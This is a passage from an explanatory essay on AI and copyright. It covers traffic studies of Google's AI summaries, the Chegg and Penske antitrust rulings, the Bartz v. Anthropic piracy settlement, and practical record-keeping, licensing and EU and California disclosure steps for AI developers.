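A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who sees the summaries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports the results of what appears to be the same experiment. The summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased searches that ended without a click by 33 percent, and users reported no more satisfaction with their searches. The drop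 in Pew's data, from 15 to 8 percent, is larger, at about 47 percent. This difference is consistent with Google tending to put summaries on searches that lead to fewer clicks anyway, though the two studies also covered different people at different times.

Evidence from publishers supports the same conclusion but is less reliable, because publishers with the worst losses have the most reason to talk about them and a site can lose visitors for several reasons at once. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, whose members reported that visits from Google search fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic.

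The effect also varies between sites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* uses Wikipedia's public records of where its readers come from, and contrasts its findings with another study's evidence that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit. The Wikipedia estimates probably understate any effect on searches that showed a summary, because the data also cover many searches that didn't.

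Google disputes the publishers' account. Its spokesman said that people search more because of AI Overviews, that Google still sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day, and that the summaries send visitors to a wider range of sites (PC Gamer's *One educational company accuses Google's AI summary* quotes him). His account could be true even if each search produces fewer clicks. If the 38 percent figure held everywhere, people would have to make about 61 percent more searches to make up for the lost clicks. A two-week experiment can't show whether their habits change that much over a year. Some sites can also lose visitors even if the summaries send people to a wider range of sites overall.

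### Chegg's missing visitors

Chegg, which sells online homework help, sued Google in February 2025. eWeek's *Chegg Files Seminal Antitrust Lawsuit About Google's AI Overviews Feature* quotes Chegg's chief executive, Nathan Schultz, as saying that Google was using Chegg's content "to keep visitors on their own platform". Chegg was considering a sale or another major change to its business, and Schultz blamed Google's AI summaries.

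Chegg didn't sue Google for copyright infringement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued Over AI Overviews For Hurting Traffic & Revenue* reproduces the company's list of its three main arguments, which were that Google had forced Chegg to supply content in exchange for a place in search results, had abused its monopoly in search, and had enriched itself unfairly. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, later brought a similar antitrust suit.

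Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Chegg's and Penske's antitrust suits over Google's AI Overviews on September 30, 2026. The companies said that publishers had an arrangement with Google to supply content in return for visitors. Mehta answered that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). He wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but that antitrust law could not take the place of legislation (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). It was the publishers' second major defeat of the year over the summaries (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). Chegg and Penske can appeal.

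The ruling leaves open whether the summaries infringe copyright, but it makes publishers rely more on copyright law, which covers only some of their losses.

### Which lost visits count?

Copyright law doesn't protect facts, so the visits a website loses when a summary repeats facts don't count as copyright harm. For example, Chegg has no copyright claim over the visitor, and perhaps subscriber, it loses when a student finds the boiling point of ethanol in an AI Overview.

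The traffic studies can't separate these losses from the ones caused by copied expression, because they compare pages that have a summary with pages that don't. A more useful experiment would compare two kinds of summary. Take the invented story about the bridge at Port Harlow, and suppose that out of every hundred people who search for it:

| What the search page shows | People who open the newspaper's story |
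|---|---|
| No summary | 15 |
| Summary A, with the facts reworded and rearranged | 9 |
| Summary B, which follows the story sentence by sentence | 8 |

In this made-up example, the newspaper loses seven visits to summary B, but it would have lost six of them even if the company had used the lawful summary A. The company could argue that its copying caused the loss of only one visit. The newspaper could reply that nobody offered readers summary A, so the copy they were offered caused the loss of all seven.

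The company's calculation fits the rule about facts better, and the Google Books decision supports it. But the Second Circuit found that Comline's close paraphrases competed with Nikkei's articles without first asking Nikkei to do this kind of subtraction. Publishers would still be wise to commission the experiment, because a large gap between the two summaries would be much better evidence than a fall in total traffic.

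Click data can also help show what a summary is for, as it did when Meltwater called itself a search engine. Publishers can use the 1 percent figure in the same way against a company that describes its AI summaries as a guide to the sources. Google has a better answer than Meltwater did, because Google's ordinary search results appear on the same page and people still click on them in 8 percent of searches.

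Lost licence fees are another possible harm. Google has begun a pilot programme that pays about 100 publishers for contributions to its AI products, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). If such payments become common, a publisher outside the programme could cite them as evidence of a licensing market, as AP did with the excerpts it licensed to Meltwater's competitors. Google could reply that it pays for cooperation and convenience, and that nobody needs a licence to repeat facts.

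None of these studies measured book sales. Someone who finds a recipe in a search summary may not need the recipe site, but a reader of 150 words about a thriller might buy the book, decide against it, or never have considered buying it. A court can learn little from evidence about web pages about which of these outcomes is most common, so a novelist who claims that chatbot summaries hurt her sales will need her own figures.

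## What should AI developers do with their data and outputs?

Developers have to choose training texts and decide what their products may show people before the courts settle most of these disputes. Statutes require some precautions and penalise companies that ignore them. Courts have decided cases partly on the basis of others, though the next judge may be free to disagree. The rest are merely prudent steps that make a lawsuit less likely or easier to defend.

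### Get a lawful copy (supported by a ruling)

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and planned to keep them "forever", including books it had decided not to train on. According to the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup treated the library as a separate use that replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. He held that later buying copies of the plaintiffs' books did not undo the infringement.

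Alsup doubted that downloading a pirated book, training on it immediately and deleting it could ever be fair use, but he didn't decide the question. Judge Chhabria was more lenient in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where he treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training. A developer who relies on Chhabria's view saves only the price of the books and risks an appeals court disagreeing with him.

Anthropic eventually spent many millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy and nobody outside the company received it. A developer who copies this method should keep purchase receipts and proof that the paper copies were destroyed. The developer should also limit who can open the scans, since Alsup criticised the lack of such controls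 on Anthropic's pirated copies.

### What the pirated books cost

*Bartz* never reached a trial on damages. Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle and a possible award of more than $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. That is roughly the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work multiplied by seven million copies. The settlement's final list had only 482,460 works, partly because it left out books without a registered copyright. The maximum for the listed works would have been about $72 billion.

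Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each work, four times the statutory minimum of $750.
- It must destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them.
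- The owners give up only their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied the works up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic does later.

Owners claimed payment for 440,490 works, or 91 percent of the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 per work after fees, which authors usually share equally with their publishers. Several appeals followed in August. In November, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the week of November 23 as the expected date for the first payments, about 70 percent of each award. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued separately.

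Anthropic also stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on either library. If that is true, it paid $1.5 billion over books it never used in a commercial model. A company may therefore become liable as soon as an engineer downloads a pirate collection in case it proves useful, whatever the company later does with the files. The payment also didn't give Anthropic a licence for future training.

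### Record where each text came from (supported by a ruling)

A developer that claims fair use has to prove it, so missing records hurt its case. Anthropic gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes, then took it back. Judge Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic".

Developers should record where each text came from, when, how and on what terms they got it, and which models they trained on it. For a web page, it is also worth saving the site's terms and robots.txt file as they stood when the page was collected, because the site may change them later. In the EU, the right to mine a page depends partly on whether its owner had opted out.

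Accurate records can also help plaintiffs, which is presumably one reason companies are reluctant to keep them. But Amodei's remark about the "slog" came out in *Bartz* anyway, and a developer without records can't show which of its books it bought.

### Keep free texts apart from the digests built on them (supported by a ruling)

Ross had ten million free court opinions but lost because its contractors also used Westlaw's headnotes. A developer that wants opinions should get them from the courts and remove any headnotes, synopses or classification numbers a publisher has added.

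The ruling doesn't require developers to supervise their contractors, but doing so is prudent. Ross accepted responsibility for its contractors' copying, so Montgomery-Reeves didn't need to decide whether a developer is responsible for such copying. Few developers would want to be the first to contest it.

A contract should list the sources that writers may use and require them to record the source of every item. The developer can then check samples as Ross's own expert did, by comparing training questions with the publisher's headnotes and the court opinions. If a question is much closer to the headnote than to the opinion, the writer probably had the headnote open. The developer needs lawful access to the headnotes for this check and should make sure that its subscription allows it.

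### Set separate rules for training and retrieval (prudent)

Permission to train on a page doesn't imply permission to retrieve it for an answer. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for news publishers, told the Copyright Office in its *Summary of ex parte meeting* (2024) that retrieval raises its own copyright questions, because the system takes a particular article to answer a particular question. It also complained that some retrieval products could get past paywalls, and that publishers could keep their work out of Gemini's training but apparently not out of Google's AI search summaries unless they left ordinary search too.

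A developer could set separate permissions for training on, fetching, quoting and storing each source. The system should normally delete fetched articles once it has written its answer. Otherwise they may stay in saved chats, and if the developer later trains on those chats, it will also train on articles that nobody cleared for that use. The system should also stop at a paywall unless the developer has a licence, particularly in Europe, where the Court of Justice may follow Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on unlawful access.

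### Check how closely an answer follows its source (supported by rulings)

After *Nihon*, no word limit guarantees that an AI answer doesn't infringe, and a fixed limit can allow copying of most of a short article, as Meltwater's did. A limit proportional to the source's length is better, but it is only a precaution and doesn't prevent close paraphrase.

The invented story about the bridge at Port Harlow shows why a filter that looks for copied wording is a poor way to catch infringing summaries. Summary B, which probably infringes, never repeats more than six of the newspaper's words in a row, and summary A, which is lawful, never repeats more than three. A filter that blocks twenty identical words in a row would pass both. A filter that blocks six would stop summary B, but it would also block any answer that shared the phrase "at the end of the day" with its source.

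A second check could match each sentence of the answer to the most similar sentence in the source. Summary B's four sentences match the newspaper's first four in order, while Summary A tells the story in a different order. If an answer's sentences follow the source's order, the developer could have the system rewrite it from a list of the facts.

There is little public evidence on how well filters work. Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters in *Bartz* without having to test them. Some safeguards failed in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with the first Harry Potter book and in the Munich case over song lyrics, but neither shows how often ordinary users receive copied text or how many lawful answers the filters block. A developer can measure both on its own product, and the results would be useful evidence if it had to defend the product in court.

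### Treat fiction and news differently (supported by early rulings)

Judge Stein ruled opposite ways on ChatGPT's summaries of news and of novels, so a developer that applies the same limits to both will be too strict with news or too loose with novels.

For news, the system can give all the facts, in its own order and preferably from several sources. For a novel still in copyright, it can give the premise, a short account of the plot, and as much analysis as the user wants, with brief quotations where needed. It should decline to retell the book chapter by chapter unless the company has a licence. It is easier to recognise a request for such a retelling than to catch the output with a text filter, because a 60-word summary may replace thirteen pages without repeating any of their sentences.

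Linking to sources is prudent, but a link doesn't excuse copying. If records show that hardly anyone clicks the links, those records may be used as evidence against the developer.

### Publish what the law requires (required by law)

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The provider must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model, even if the model is free and open source.

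The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the large public datasets they used, describe their web crawlers, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies must list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000 domains. Providers can give little detail about licensed data, and they can leave out material fetched through retrieval unless they train the model on it.

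The summary doesn't have to list individual works. A large newspaper may find its website listed, but a novelist usually won't learn whether a developer used her book. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular site.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the EU couldn't enforce them for a year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first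 formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026 to generative AI systems available to the public there. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). They include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains.

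Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds, arguing that information about its training data is a trade secret. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) said in July that a decision was likely later in the year. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

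Neither law makes training lawful, so a company that describes its datasets accurately can still infringe copyright. The description may also help copyright owners decide to sue.

### Buy licences that name the use (prudent)

Both California judges held that authors have no right to a market in training licences, so a developer there may not need a licence. Having one still removes the risk for the uses it covers, but it may cover fewer uses than the developer assumes. For example, the licence that AP sold for short excerpts would not have covered training a model or writing summaries.

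Amazon's agreement with *The New York Times*, announced in May 2025, is broader, covering summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa as well as training. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year. For books, HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year training licence in 2024 at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. The terms limited copied output to 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of the book. Those limits come from a contract, so they don't show what a court would allow without one.

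Few licensing agreements have public prices. The News/Media Alliance told the Copyright Office that licensing was feasible, including through collective schemes, but gave no figures. A developer should ask for separate terms on training, retrieval, summaries and quotations. It should also ask what happens when the licence ends, because an article is harder to remove from a trained model than from a database.

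### An inventory of five collections

Suppose a start-up in Ohio sells a chatbot to students and small law firms in the United States and Europe. It holds two million opinions from court websites, 60,000 headnotes from a legal database it subscribes to, 3,000 modern novels that it bought and scanned, and a news feed licensed for headlines and 50-word extracts. It also has 400 study guides to modern novels, which a contractor downloaded from a website whose name nobody recorded.

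| Collection | Uses with good support | Main risks | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | Training, retrieval, quotation and summaries | A publisher's additions left in the files | Whether copyright covers a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words |
| Headnotes | Staff research, as the subscription allows | Training a rival to the database, which the *Ross* ruling condemns; breach of the subscription terms | Whether a general-purpose model could use them |
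| Novels | Training, under two California rulings; criticism with short quotations | Chapter-by-chapter retellings; memorised passages | Whether appeals courts will agree about training; how short a plot summary must be |
| News feed | Licensed extracts; facts in new words and a new order | Close paraphrase; training or storage that the licence doesn't cover | Whether fetching an unlicensed article to summarise it is fair use |
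| Study guides | None until the company has lawful copies | Piracy; claims from both the guide's publisher and the novelist | Whether a guide's own fair use defence helps someone who copies the guide |

The start-up should deal with the study guides first. It should restrict access to the files, find out where they came from and ask a lawyer before deleting them, since deletion could destroy evidence if a dispute has begun. If it wants guides, it can buy them. Removing a novel from the training data may not stop the chatbot from retelling the plot if the company keeps a detailed guide to that novel in the data.

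The developer should keep all the headnotes out of training, because the chatbot will compete with the database for the same lawyers. Writers can create training questions from the opinions instead, though this will cost more.

Before release, the company can give the model 50-token passages from the novels and check whether it continues them word for word. It should start with the best-known books, which are the most likely to be memorised. For the European market, if the company adapted someone else's model enough to count as a provider, the public summary of its training data needs to cover only the data it used to adapt the model.

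### Who can afford to be careful?

A strong objection to this caution is that it favours rich companies. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and continue, but a start-up could not pay that or match Amazon's payments to the *Times*. If every developer buys licences to be safe, publishers can cite those licences as evidence of a market, and companies that can't afford them will find it harder to argue fair use.

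The objection is weaker for books, because Alsup's ruling lets a developer buy a used copy and scan it without a licence. If second-hand books cost $5 each, 300,000 of them would cost $1.5 million before scanning, a thousandth of what Anthropic paid to settle. Court opinions and out-of-copyright books cost even less. The EU has also reduced the disclosure burden for small companies, though they still need somebody to keep the records.

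Caution also has drawbacks for readers. A chatbot that refuses every request about a modern novel won't help a student who asks why a scene is funny, though copyright law has long favoured this kind of use. Small publishers may lose out too if AI companies sign licences only with the largest ones and leave the rest out of their answers.

The objection is strongest for news. A start-up can't buy a second-hand copy of this morning's reporting, and no court has decided whether it may fetch an article just to extract the facts. Until one does, a large company can pay for a licence or risk a lawsuit, while a small one may have to leave the article out.
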